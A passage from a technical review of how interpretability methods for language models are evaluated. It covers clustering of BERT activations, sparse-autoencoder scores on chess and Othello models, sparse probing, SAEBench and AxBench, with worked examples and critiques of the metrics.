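| CCG | Agglomerative | Sample | 67.2% | 22.6% | 0.45 |
| CCG | K-means | Sample | 70.5% | 23.6% | 0.47 |
| CCG | Leader | Full | 73.5% | 25.5% | 0.50 |
| CCG | K-means | Full | 76.8% | 25.9% | 0.51 |
| Semantic tags | Agglomerative | Sample | 46.8% | 50.7% | 0.49 |
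| Semantic tags | K-means | Sample | 58.8% | 59.7% | 0.59 |
| Semantic tags | Leader | Full | 58.2% | 61.2% | 0.60 |
| Semantic tags | K-means | Full | 68.0% | 67.2% | 0.68 |

K-means did at least as well as agglomerative clustering on the same data, and more data helped further. On parts of speech, switching to k-means raised alignment by 12 points and left coverage unchanged, while using the full dataset added another 8 points of alignment and 15 of coverage. The coverage percentages fit a list of 45 parts of speech better than the 48 given in the paper. If the list had 45, then 60.0 percent coverage is 27 labels, 75.5 percent is 34, and k-means covered two more labels than leader clustering on the full data.

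Leader clustering had slightly higher combined scores than k-means on CCG in the two layers below. At layer 10, leader clustering had higher alignment than k-means (79.0 against 75.2 percent) but lower coverage (20.9 against 23.2 percent). On parts of speech, k-means also beat agglomerative clustering in RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, two relatives of BERT, though it only tied with leader clustering in XLM-RoBERTa.

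K-means needed 14 gigabytes of memory and about nine hours of processor time to cluster the full part-of-speech data, while agglomerative clustering needed 450 gigabytes and about 14 hours for only about a quarter of it.

The CCG rows show high alignment with low coverage. Most clusters match a label, but about three-quarters of the labels have no cluster. Coverage is low partly because 600 clusters could cover at most 47 percent of 1,272 labels. The opposite pattern appears in Llama-2-7B, a Meta model whose activations Hawasly and colleagues clustered without extra training of the model. At layer 20, only 27.5 percent of the clusters matched a part of speech, but these matches covered 55.6 percent of the labels.

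The choice of words to cluster also strongly affects both scores. When Hawasly and colleagues left out words that occurred fewer than five times or more than a thousand times, alignment in Llama fell to 22.2 percent and coverage to 28.9 percent. Some of that drop was probably inevitable, since categories such as determiners and pronouns consist mostly of very common words. A different choice of words may also explain a large discrepancy between two of the BERT studies. Durrani and colleagues used agglomerative clustering with the same K and threshold on a BERT model trained to label parts of speech, and more than 80 percent of the clusters in its final layers were aligned. Hawasly and colleagues got 47.8 percent.

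The advantage of k-means may not hold for other goals. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, agree that agglomerative clustering is impractical for large datasets, but write that k-means clusters are often shallow or dominated by word frequency. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) tests how well clustering methods recover a language's vocabulary from recorded speech. K-means tends to make clusters of similar size, but in any language a few words are very common and most are rare. On French, with 7,776 clusters for each method, agglomerative clustering scored 33 on the paper's F1 measure and k-means scored 17. Clusters of similar size may do less harm when the labels are parts of speech, because these are much broader than individual words.

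### Choosing the number of clusters

Hawasly and colleagues kept K at 600 throughout, so their results don't show how alignment and coverage change with K. Part of the answer follows from the definitions. If a cluster that is 96 percent verbs splits in two, at least one part must be at least 96 percent verbs, so "verb" is still covered. Cutting a tree of clusters more finely therefore cannot reduce coverage, unless the parts become too small to count. Alignment can fall at a split because the other part may be a mixture, but it reaches 100 percent if every cluster is a single word. With K-means, coverage can fall as K increases, because the algorithm builds new clusters for each K.

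Because very small clusters match labels easily, researchers can't just choose the K with the highest alignment. Sajjad and colleagues tried two standard methods that don't use labels.

The elbow method dates from 1953. The researcher runs the clustering with increasing numbers of clusters, K, and plots the distortion, which is the average squared distance between the data points and their centroids. Distortion falls as K grows. If the data has a natural number of clusters, the curve should fall steeply up to that number and slowly afterwards, which leaves a bend. The four activations from the earlier toy example, (7, 1), (7, −1), (1, 2) and (1, −2), have a distortion of 11.5 with one cluster, 2.5 with two, 0.5 with three and 0 with four, so the bend is at K = 2.

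The silhouette method, which Peter Rousseeuw published in 1987, checks whether points are closer to their own cluster than to the next one. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A point's silhouette is close to 1 if the point sits well inside its cluster, around 0 if it lies between two clusters, and negative if it is closer to another cluster. A point alone in its cluster gets 0. The researcher picks the K with the highest average silhouette. In the toy example, the point (7, 1) has a = 2 and b ≈ 6.4 when K = 2, so its silhouette is about 0.69. The average over all four points is 0.53 with two clusters and 0.34 with three, so this method also gives K = 2.

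On the activations of real models, the two methods gave very different results, and neither was useful. Sajjad and colleagues found no bend in the distortion curve, which kept falling as K grew, even when many clusters had fewer than five words. They give the example of a cluster that contains only "good" and "great", which counts as a perfect match for "adjective" but reveals little about how the model organises adjectives. The silhouette method selected just 10 clusters, which could cover at most 10 parts of speech.

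They therefore tried values from 200 to 1,600 in steps of 200 and chose 1,000 as a reasonable balance between many tiny clusters and a few huge ones, though they acknowledge that it may not be the best value. Dalvi and colleagues had also found both methods unreliable and chosen 1,000 for similar reasons. Durrani and colleagues reported the same problem but chose 600.

There may be no single correct K. Dalvi and colleagues showed annotators 187 pairs of neighbouring clusters in the tree and asked whether each pair would make a meaningful group if merged. The annotators said yes for 142 pairs (76 percent). For example, a cluster of American rock bands and a cluster of British ones combine into a cluster of rock bands. If both levels are meaningful, any choice of K will miss one of them.

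Sajjad and colleagues and Durrani and colleagues both report that their findings are not sensitive to K. Those findings are mostly patterns across layers, such as grammatical categories being more prominent in the higher layers of BERT, and they looked much the same with 600 and 1,000 clusters. An alignment of 50 percent at one K may still not be comparable with 50 percent at another.

Most later studies use a fixed number of clusters. *From Words to Waves*, by Ersoy, Mousi and colleagues, uses the formulas of Hawasly and colleagues to compare speech and text models, with K = 600 and a threshold of 90 percent. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses 400 clusters for its agglomerative baseline.

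### Clusters that match no label

Dalvi and colleagues found three kinds of unmatched cluster in BERT. Some combined two or more labels, as in a cluster of singular and plural nouns for food and plants. Others, such as a cluster of compound words, had a clear theme that no label described. The researchers could not make sense of the rest.

They had three annotators examine 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer, including ones that matched a label. The annotators saw the words in each cluster along with the sentences they came from, and judged 243 of the clusters, or 87 percent, to be meaningful. Sajjad and colleagues found that 47 percent of BERT's clusters matched some label, averaged over all layers. The two studies used different samples of words, but if both figures held for the same clusters, at least three-quarters of the unmatched ones would be meaningful.

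The 87 percent may be too high. People are good at finding a theme in a list of words, and the study didn't include random clusters as a control to show how often they would find one by accident. The reported agreement, a kappa of 0.61 (where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), is also hard to interpret, because Dalvi and colleagues compared each annotator with the final consolidated answer, which the annotators' own answers had helped to determine.

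Sajjad and colleagues tested how well combinations of labels matched the clusters. Between 13 and 26 percent of clusters, depending on the model, matched a single part of speech. Allowing up to three parts of speech to make up the required 90 percent raised this to between 38 and 65 percent. Many of the clusters that failed to match a single part of speech therefore cut across fine grammatical distinctions, such as different forms of verbs with related meanings. However, a match means less when it can combine more labels, because enough labels together will describe any cluster.

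Even when a cluster matches a label, the label can leave out what is interesting about the cluster. Dalvi and colleagues found two clusters of decimal numbers, one of percentages and one of amounts of money, and both match the same label, "cardinal number". Another cluster grouped "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper" and "Nanny", even where the sentence didn't indicate anyone's sex. Dalvi and colleagues see this as a bias that BERT picked up from its training text. Lists of parts of speech have no category for such a bias, so the cluster could at most be labelled as a group of nouns.

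## Scoring features against chess and Othello boards

Labels for words are never entirely reliable, because taggers make mistakes, category lists leave things out, and a search for chemical elements will also match the verb "lead". In a board game, however, a short program can work out exactly what is on every square after every move, so some researchers test feature discovery on small language models trained only on game records.

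### A partial answer key

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses two language models trained on board games, both with eight layers and 512-dimensional activations. OthelloGPT learned from 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. ChessGPT learned from 16 million games people played on the website Lichess, written in standard notation such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Both were trained only to predict the next token, which is a move in Othello and a single character in chess.

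The transcripts list the moves but not the board. In Othello, a player places a disc on an 8×8 grid and flips to their own colour any opposing discs trapped in a line between the new disc and another of their own. One move can change who owns several squares, so the only way to know who owns a square is to replay the game.

The activations of OthelloGPT and ChessGPT seem to encode the state of the board. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained a linear probe on OthelloGPT's activations to classify each square as empty, the player's own or the opponent's. At the layer they studied, the probe classified 99.4 percent of squares correctly. Linear probes also work on ChessGPT, but in both games they need labels from the point of view of the player to move ("mine" and "yours"). They fail on ChessGPT when the labels are "white" and "black".

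Probes show that the activations contain information about the board, so a good set of features should capture it. This gives researchers only a partial standard for scoring features, because the probes don't show how the model divides that information up. A feature could represent one piece on one square, a common arrangement of several pieces, or something not tied to particular squares, such as a threat to the queen.

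### Coverage

Karvonen and colleagues use the term "board state property" for any yes-or-no fact about a position, such as "there is a white knight on f3". Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares give 768 such properties in chess, and two colours of disc give 128 in Othello. For chess, they also listed strategic properties, such as whether the player to move is in check.

To compare a feature with a property, they turn the feature's strength into a yes or no. Let fᵢ(x) be the strength of feature i on activation x, and let mᵢ be the highest strength it reaches in the data. For a cut-off t between 0 and 1,

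φᵢₜ(x) = 1 if fᵢ(x) > t × mᵢ, and 0 otherwise

The coverage of a set G of properties is then

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ max over t and i of F1(φᵢₜ; g)

where the sum runs over every property g in G, and |G| is the number of properties. For each property, the formula finds the single feature that detects it best and takes that feature's F1. The average of these values is the score. It is 1 if every property has a feature that detects it perfectly.

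Scoring features by F1 is stricter than the threshold matching of Hawasly and colleagues, in which one small, pure cluster is enough to cover a label. A feature that is active on only a tenth of the boards with a knight on f3 has low recall, so its F1 is low even if it is never active on other boards.

Karvonen and colleagues tried cut-offs from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and the best was usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2. Their printed formula allows a different cut-off for each property, but in the text they describe choosing one for the whole dictionary, as Cao and colleagues also do. Separate cut-offs would give scores at least as high as a single one.

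### Board reconstruction

Board reconstruction measures how much of the position someone could recover by looking at all the active features together. The researchers first go through a set of training games and note, for each feature, every property for which it has a precision of at least 0.95. They then use these notes to predict the board in games that played no part in the first step:

P(g, x) = 1 if φᵢₜ(x) = 1 for any feature i with precision ≥ 0.95 for g, and 0 otherwise

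For each position, they compare the full list of predictions with the true board and calculate F1 across all the properties. The score is the average over N test positions:

board reconstruction = (1/N) Σ max over t of F1(P(x); true board at x)

A feature can count towards several properties, and it doesn't need high recall for any of them. The score depends on whether the features together reconstruct the board.

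For example, suppose there are twelve positions and only two properties. A knight is on f3 in positions 1 to 8, and a pawn is on e4 in positions 5 to 12. A dictionary has six features, each active in two positions.

| Feature | Active in positions | Knight on f3 | Pawn on e4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | Yes | No |
| B | 3, 4 | Yes | No |
| C | 5, 6 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 7, 8 | Yes | Yes |
| E | 9, 10 | No | Yes |
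| F | 11, 12 | No | Yes |

The best feature for the knight has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/8, which gives an F1 of 0.4. The best feature for the pawn also has an F1 of 0.4, so coverage is 0.4. But the active feature always shows which of the two pieces are present, so board reconstruction is 1.

If feature F were missing, the last two boards would be reconstructed as empty, and the reconstruction score would drop to 10/12, or 0.83. Coverage would stay at 0.4, because feature E detects the pawn just as well as F.

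The scores can also differ in the other direction. Suppose one feature replaces A to D and is active in positions 1 to 9. It detects the knight with a precision of 8/9 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.94. It is also now the best detector of the pawn, with an F1 of 0.59, so coverage rises to 0.76. But its precision is below 0.95 for both pieces, so board reconstruction does not use it. Only the last four boards are still correct, so the reconstruction score is 0.33.

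### Results

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on activations from the sixth layer. The table shows the best score of any of these SAEs, as well as scores for SAEs trained on a copy of each model with random weights and for linear probes trained with the correct labels.

| Method | Chess coverage | Othello coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
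| SAE, random model | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The SAEs were trained without boards or labels, yet their features recover most of the position. The low scores on the random models show that this recovery depends on something the models learned. An appendix to the paper gives lower figures for the same chess properties, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, but does not explain the difference.

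Reconstruction scores are well above coverage scores in both games, as in the worked example. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the many features that detect arrangements of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* concludes from the gap between the SAEs and the probes that SAEs miss some of the information in the activations. That is likely, but the size of the gap also depends on the rule for reading the features. A feature with a precision of 0.94 contributes nothing, and neither does a pair of features that identifies a piece only in combination. The paper warns that a different rule could give qualitatively different results.

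An SAE may also improve on the model's own neurons by less than the random-model row suggests. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) applied both measures to 4,096 neurons in one layer of a chess model they had trained, without an SAE. The neurons scored 0.36 on coverage and 0.61 on reconstruction. These figures come from a different model, so they are only roughly comparable with those in the table.

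Chess scores also depend heavily on which pieces are counted. Early in a game most pieces are still on their starting squares, so the move number alone is enough to predict much of the board. Karvonen and colleagues therefore don't count pieces on their starting squares. An SAE on ChessGPT's first layer, where probes find very little information about the board, has a reconstruction score of 0.01 with this exclusion and 0.52 without it.

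The strategic properties have a similar problem. The table lists some of them, with the scores for SAEs on the trained model and on the random model.

| Property | Probe | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | Reconstruction, trained | Reconstruction, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
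| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Opponent threatens a given square | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

En passant is a pawn capture available only on the move right after an opposing pawn advances two squares. It is rare, and the random model's features miss it almost completely, so the trained model's score of 0.90 is impressive. The score of 0.96 for the queen means very little, because the random model's features do nearly as well. Karvonen and colleagues explain that scores can be high whenever a property correlates with the move number or with a visible pattern in the text.

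Coverage for "can give check" is barely higher on the trained model than on the random one, probably because F1 has no fixed chance level. An always-active feature has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of positions with the property. If the player can give check in 35 percent of positions, that feature's F1 is 0.52. Coverage is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline, particularly for common properties.

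Even the probes reach only 0.68 on forks and 0.67 on pins. ChessGPT may not represent these properties linearly, or at all, so an SAE's failure to find them does not necessarily indicate a flaw in the SAE.

### Blank squares and the Othello figures

The Othello coverage scores are probably too low because of how the evaluation code treats blank squares. Each of the 64 squares can be the player's own, the opponent's or blank, which makes 192 properties. The measures exclude blank squares, so only 128 properties can score above zero. Cao and colleagues, who used the 2024 evaluation code, report that it still divides the total by 192. Even a perfect dictionary would then have a coverage of 128/192, or 0.667.

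It is less clear whether this cap applies to the 2024 figures. Karvonen and colleagues define the Othello set as 128 properties, and dividing by 128 would produce no cap. The cap also can't have applied to the probes, whose coverage was 0.99. But Cao and colleagues left their own coverage scores uncorrected to keep them comparable with the 2024 results, which implies that the 2024 SAE scores have the same cap.

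The random-model score supports this. An Othello game starts with four discs and each move adds one, so in an average position about half the squares are occupied, and each player owns about a quarter of the board. A feature that is always active would have a precision of about 0.25 for a typical property, so its F1 would be about 0.4. Multiplying by 128/192 gives 0.27, the score in the table. The match could be a coincidence, since the paper doesn't report whether the random-model SAEs had such a feature.

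If the cap applies, the corrected Othello coverage is 0.78 for the trained model and about 0.41 for the random one. The correction would remove more than half of the apparent gap between the SAEs and the probes, and would put Othello coverage far above chess coverage instead of slightly above it. The same mistake would matter much less in chess, where blank is only one of a square's 13 states. The Othello score of 0.95 for board reconstruction shows that this metric doesn't have the cap.

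### Comparing dictionaries

Karvonen and colleagues wanted measures that could detect differences between SAEs that older measures miss. Their main example is dictionary width. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 features did equally well on loss recovered at a given L0, but the larger ones had higher coverage and better board reconstruction. The researchers had expected the larger dictionaries to be better because they have more capacity, so they took the result as support for the new measures.

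Part of the increase in coverage might come simply from having more features. The formula uses the best-matching feature for each property, so twice as many features give twice as many chances of a good match. The paper doesn't separate this effect from a real improvement in the features.

P-annealing, the training method that the same paper introduced, also did well on the new measures. In chess, standard SAEs trained this way had about the same coverage as Gated SAEs, even though Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss and need 50 percent more computation per run.

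The old and new measures otherwise agree. Coverage and board reconstruction were both highest around the bend in the curve of loss recovered against L0, where the SAEs reconstruct activations well with few active features. Features inspected by hand were also most coherent there.

A later test found much smaller differences between designs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), which Adam Karvonen also co-authored, compared Matryoshka SAEs with ReLU, p-annealed, Gated and TopK SAEs on ChessGPT. The best scores of all the designs were close together. Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as the others on both measures up to an L0 of about 150, and somewhat worse at higher L0.

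In the same paper, Bussmann and colleagues found clear advantages for Matryoshka SAEs in several other tests on Gemma-2-2B. They suggest that ChessGPT's small size partly explains the weaker results on that model at high L0. ChessGPT's activations have 512 dimensions, so 150 active features are a large fraction of what the model can represent. Even the highest L0 they used on Gemma is a much smaller fraction. They based their main conclusions on Gemma because it is closer to the models people use. A good score on a chess model may therefore be a poor guide to choosing an SAE design for a large language model.

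Cao and colleagues found a much wider spread on OthelloGPT. They compared eight types of SAE, each with 8,192 features, and chose the SAE of each type with an L0 closest to 219 (the actual values ran from 184 to 260). Board reconstruction scores, which pooled all squares and positions before calculating F1, still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938.

Two SAEs with the same width and nearly the same L0 can differ enormously in how much of the board their features reveal. Cao and colleagues selected each SAE for its sparsity, not its score, and some types may do much better at another L0, so the range is not a ranking of designs. Five of the SAEs came from the 2024 collection and used raw activations, while the three new ones used rescaled activations.

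This may also explain the contrast with the Matryoshka test, where the designs had similar best scores, which tended to occur at an L0 below 150. Cao and colleagues held L0 well above that level, where some designs could score below their peak. The two studies also used different games and partly different designs, and no experiment has separated these explanations.

The two board measures don't always rise and fall together either. Yang and colleagues compared MoE-X, their mixture-of-experts design, with a standard one, the Switch Transformer, using the neurons themselves as features. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer consists of several parallel networks, and only a few of them run on each token.

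| Model | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Coverage is almost tied, but MoE-X is clearly ahead on reconstruction. Most of that lead comes from using ReLU inside each parallel network. This change alone raised reconstruction to 0.829, lowered coverage slightly to 0.418, and cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to about 166. Reconstruction would be expected to benefit more than coverage, because a neuron that is inactive most of the time can identify a few arrangements of pieces very precisely without being a good detector of any single piece.

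Yang and colleagues also found that coverage kept rising during training after the model's prediction loss levelled off. Scores from chess models with different amounts of training are therefore not directly comparable, even if the models play equally well.

### Who chooses the properties

One objection to both measures is that researchers choose the properties. People describe a chess position square by square, but the model may represent it in larger units, such as openings or pawn structures. If so, an SAE that finds those units perfectly would have low coverage, and an SAE that splits them into single squares would score higher. Reading a property from the activations with a probe doesn't show that the model uses that property as a unit, because a probe is trained to predict whatever labels researchers give it.

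Karvonen accepts much of this in a post about the paper, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*. The highest coverage a faithful SAE could reach is unknown, and may be significantly below 1. Board reconstruction is partly a response to this problem, since it gives full credit to features that detect arrangements of pieces. Karvonen took the idea in part from studies of chess experts, who remember realistic positions very well but not random ones, which suggests they store meaningful patterns rather than single squares. Earlier work on OthelloGPT had looked for features with high precision and recall for one state of one square, and found them for only 33 of the 192 square-state combinations.

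Because board reconstruction allows features to represent arrangements of pieces, a feature can raise the score without anyone knowing what it means. Karvonen's example is feature 172 in a chess SAE. When the feature is active at all, there is a 98 percent chance of a white knight on f3. When it is above half of its maximum strength, there is also a 98 percent chance of a black bishop on g4. A reader of the post asked whether the feature might be tracking a particular opening. Board reconstruction would score it the same either way, and Karvonen acknowledges that the team did not measure how interpretable such features are.

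Karvonen gives three reasons to expect the models to represent the board. First, probes recover over 99 percent of it. Second, changing the activations along the probes' directions changes the models' moves accordingly, so the models use this information. Third, there are far too many possible games to memorise, yet 99.8 percent of ChessGPT's moves and 99.99 percent of OthelloGPT's are legal, which may require tracking the board. Karvonen calls it a reasonable assumption, but not a guarantee, that the models represent the board, and is less confident that ChessGPT represents strategic properties such as forks.

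The second reason is the strongest, because a model can play legal moves and yield accurate probes while still understanding the game poorly. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues on a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games. After two different openings that led to the same board, the model could accept a move in one case and reject it in the other. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The SAE studies use a version trained on random games, which did not have this weakness. ChessGPT, however, learned from human games, so the board may be a less reliable standard for scoring features in chess than in Othello.

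## Concept detection and probing

To test whether features can detect a concept, researchers use collections of texts that people have already sorted by topic, language or sentiment. They pick the features that best separate texts with the concept from texts without it, then measure how well those features separate new texts.

### Sparse probing

A classifier trained on the full activation doesn't show whether any one feature corresponds to a concept, so sparse probing limits the classifier to k features. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues do this as follows:

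1. Run the model on labelled texts, such as biographies of nurses and of people in other professions.
2. Average each feature's strength over the tokens of a text, which gives one number per feature for each text.
3. For each feature, compare its mean on the training texts that have the label with its mean on those that don't. Keep the k features with the largest differences.
4. Train a logistic regression classifier, which makes its prediction from a weighted sum, on those k numbers alone.
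5. Measure its accuracy on new texts.

Their 35 yes-or-no tasks cover professions, product categories, sentiment, human languages, programming languages and news topics.

Scores are easier to interpret alongside the accuracy obtained with the full activation and with the best single entry of the raw activation. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Rumbelow got 96 percent with the full activation and 65 percent with the best single entry. On the same layer, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues got about 72 percent with one feature from a trained SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

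With k = 1, the score is high only if one feature tracks the whole concept, which is what someone who inspects features one at a time needs. With a larger k, the classifier can combine features that each track part of the concept. For example, suppose 100 of 200 texts are legal, 50 in French and 50 in English. One feature is active on exactly the French legal texts and another on exactly the English ones. Either feature alone misses half of the legal texts, so accuracy is 75 percent with k = 1 and 100 percent with k = 2. A large k mainly tests whether the features retain the information, however it is divided among them.

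*Beyond SAEs* (2026) avoids the classifier when k = 1. It uses the feature's strength directly as the score and measures AUROC.

Sparse probing has not helped much in choosing between SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores fell in a narrow range across designs, widths and sparsity levels, and Gao and colleagues had described a similar measure as quite noisy. Sparse probing also ranks SAEs differently than reconstruction accuracy does. At the largest width, standard ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the highest k = 1 scores, although that design reconstructs activations least accurately. SAEs outscored principal components by substantially more at k = 5 than at k = 1, which suggests that SAEs often spread a concept over several features.

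### The SAEBench suite

Sparse probing is one of eight evaluations in SAEBench.

| Evaluation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How much of the model's prediction performance survives when reconstructions replace activations |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model can predict which texts activate a feature, given a description of it |
| Sparse probing | How well a classifier can detect a concept from k features |
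| Feature absorption | How often narrower features take over cases that a general feature should cover, tested on the first letters of words |
| Unlearning | How far suppressing features removes knowledge of dangerous biology while sparing other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | How well deleting features cures a classifier of an unwanted association |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting one concept's features leaves other concepts intact |
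| RAVEL | Whether swapping features changes one fact about a subject but not others |

Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining these into one score, because the scales and noise levels differ and so do the priorities of users.

SCR starts with a deliberately biased classifier. The researchers train it to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely partly on gender. They then find the features that contribute most to a separate gender classifier and set them to zero. Finally, they test the biased classifier on a balanced set, with men and women in both professions:

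SCR = (A_deleted − A_biased) / (A_ideal − A_biased)

A_biased and A_deleted are the classifier's accuracy before and after the deletion, and A_ideal is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If A_biased is 62 percent, A_deleted is 77 percent and A_ideal is 92 percent, the score is (77 − 62)/(92 − 62), or 0.5. Features that mix gender with profession give a low score, because deleting them also removes information about profession.

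TPP extends the idea to several classes, such as five professions. The researchers train one classifier per class, delete the features most important to one class, and record how much the accuracy of every classifier drops:

TPP = average drop for the class whose features they deleted − average drop for the other classes

If the first drop is 25 points and the second is 2, the score is 0.23. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, but the text treats high scores as good.)

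RAVEL measures how editing features changes the model's own output. The researchers encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", copy the values of features selected by a learned mask from Tokyo to Paris, and let the model continue. A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, the isolation score measures how often other facts stay the same, and the final score is their average. An edit that changes nothing should therefore score about 0.5, and a supervised method that the paper treats as an upper bound scored 0.87.

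Karvonen and colleagues consider deletion a stricter test than this kind of editing. Changing a few important features can alter the output even if many others also carry the concept, but setting features to zero removes the concept completely only if the researchers have found all the features that carry it.

On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs generally did best on SCR, TPP, RAVEL, absorption and sparse probing at an L0 between 40 and 200, despite mediocre reconstruction. Their lead on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M, possibly because such a small model represents professions and demographic groups less clearly. TPP and RAVEL scores, unlike SCR scores, were highest at an L0 above 400, well outside the usual range. The paper suggests that using few active features forces several concepts into the same feature.

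### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

Comparing SAEs with each other doesn't show whether they are useful to someone who wants a good detector. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and happy tweets. The inputs were last-token activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The ordinary methods were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The SAE probes used logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the classes.

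They used a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows" to test whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improves results. A practitioner trains every available probe, keeps the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and measures it on test data. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding options can lower test performance because a probe may score highest on the validation data by luck.

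Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE features to help more in difficult conditions, since a probe that starts from meaningful features should need less evidence. They tried four:

- **Little data.** They used between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Unbalanced classes.** Between 5 and 95 percent of the examples had the property.
- **Wrong labels.** They flipped up to half of the training labels.
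- **Shifted data.** They tested the probes on altered texts, such as translations.

SAE probes brought no improvement on average in the first three conditions, and the results were similar on Llama-3.1-8B. In the fourth condition, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French, because the feature was not active on the French phrase.

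Earlier work at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used all the tokens in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak baseline may explain this advantage. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2 percent of datasets. Giving the SAE probes each feature's maximum value across all tokens raised this to 19.6 percent, but it fell to 8.7 percent once the ordinary probes could also use all tokens. These percentages depend on only a few datasets. They match 1, 9 and 4 out of 46, although the paper describes a sample of 60.

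Inspecting the features had some value because it exposed labeling errors in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. One feature that responds to ungrammatical text often conflicted with CoLA's labels, and many of those labels were wrong. For example, "He will can go" was marked as grammatical. An ordinary probe also exposed the problem.

Other features show that a high detection score can be misleading. A feature active mostly on punctuation separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop. Another scored about 0.99 on three news topics, apparently by tracking text length.

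These results are stronger evidence about whether SAEs are useful than about whether their features are real. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even the model's true features might help a probe only slightly, since logistic regression can find a suitable direction without them. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on synthetic activations, where the true features are known. Ordinary probes detected the most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. In that setting, at least, SAEs do worse than ordinary probes partly because they have not learned the features accurately.

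Probing results also depend on the choice of tasks. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports clear gains for a new design on SAEBench's probing tasks, but only marginal gains on the 113 datasets.

### AxBench

The datasets above cover concepts that researchers already had labels for. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) generates labelled texts for any concept that researchers can describe. It takes 500 concepts per layer from the automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope features and uses GPT-4o-mini to write responses that include each concept. The negative examples are responses to unrelated instructions, and the test set adds harder ones that use a related word in a different sense. Each concept has 144 training texts and about 72 test texts.

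A detector gives every token a score, and the researchers combine these into one score for the text. They then calculate the AUROC for each concept and average over all 500. The table shows the main results.

| Method | How it uses the labels | Average of four layers | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Fits a direction | 0.942 | 0.946 |
| Linear probe | Fits a direction | 0.940 | 0.946 |
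| ReFT-r1 | Fits a direction | 0.938 | 0.965 |
| Asking a language model | Not at all | 0.929 | 0.921 |
| SAE, best feature | Selects a feature | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Word counts | Fits a classifier | 0.914 | 0.931 |
| SAE, described feature | Not at all | 0.695 | 0.755 |

Difference in means finds a concept's direction by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, learns a direction for both detecting a concept and steering the model towards it.

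The two SAE rows use the same dictionary. The lower row uses the feature whose description supplied the concept, which should give it an advantage. The upper row, called SAE-A in the paper, uses whichever feature has the highest AUROC on the training texts. The large gap between them suggests that many descriptions don't match what their features detect. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor result for SAEs partly reflects the quality of the descriptions.

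*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) supports this explanation with results on AxBench's steering task, where SAE features came close to a standard fine-tuning method once the researchers selected and labelled them with supervision. However, good detectors are not necessarily good for steering. In the original experiments, features selected for detection steered the model slightly worse than those with matching descriptions.

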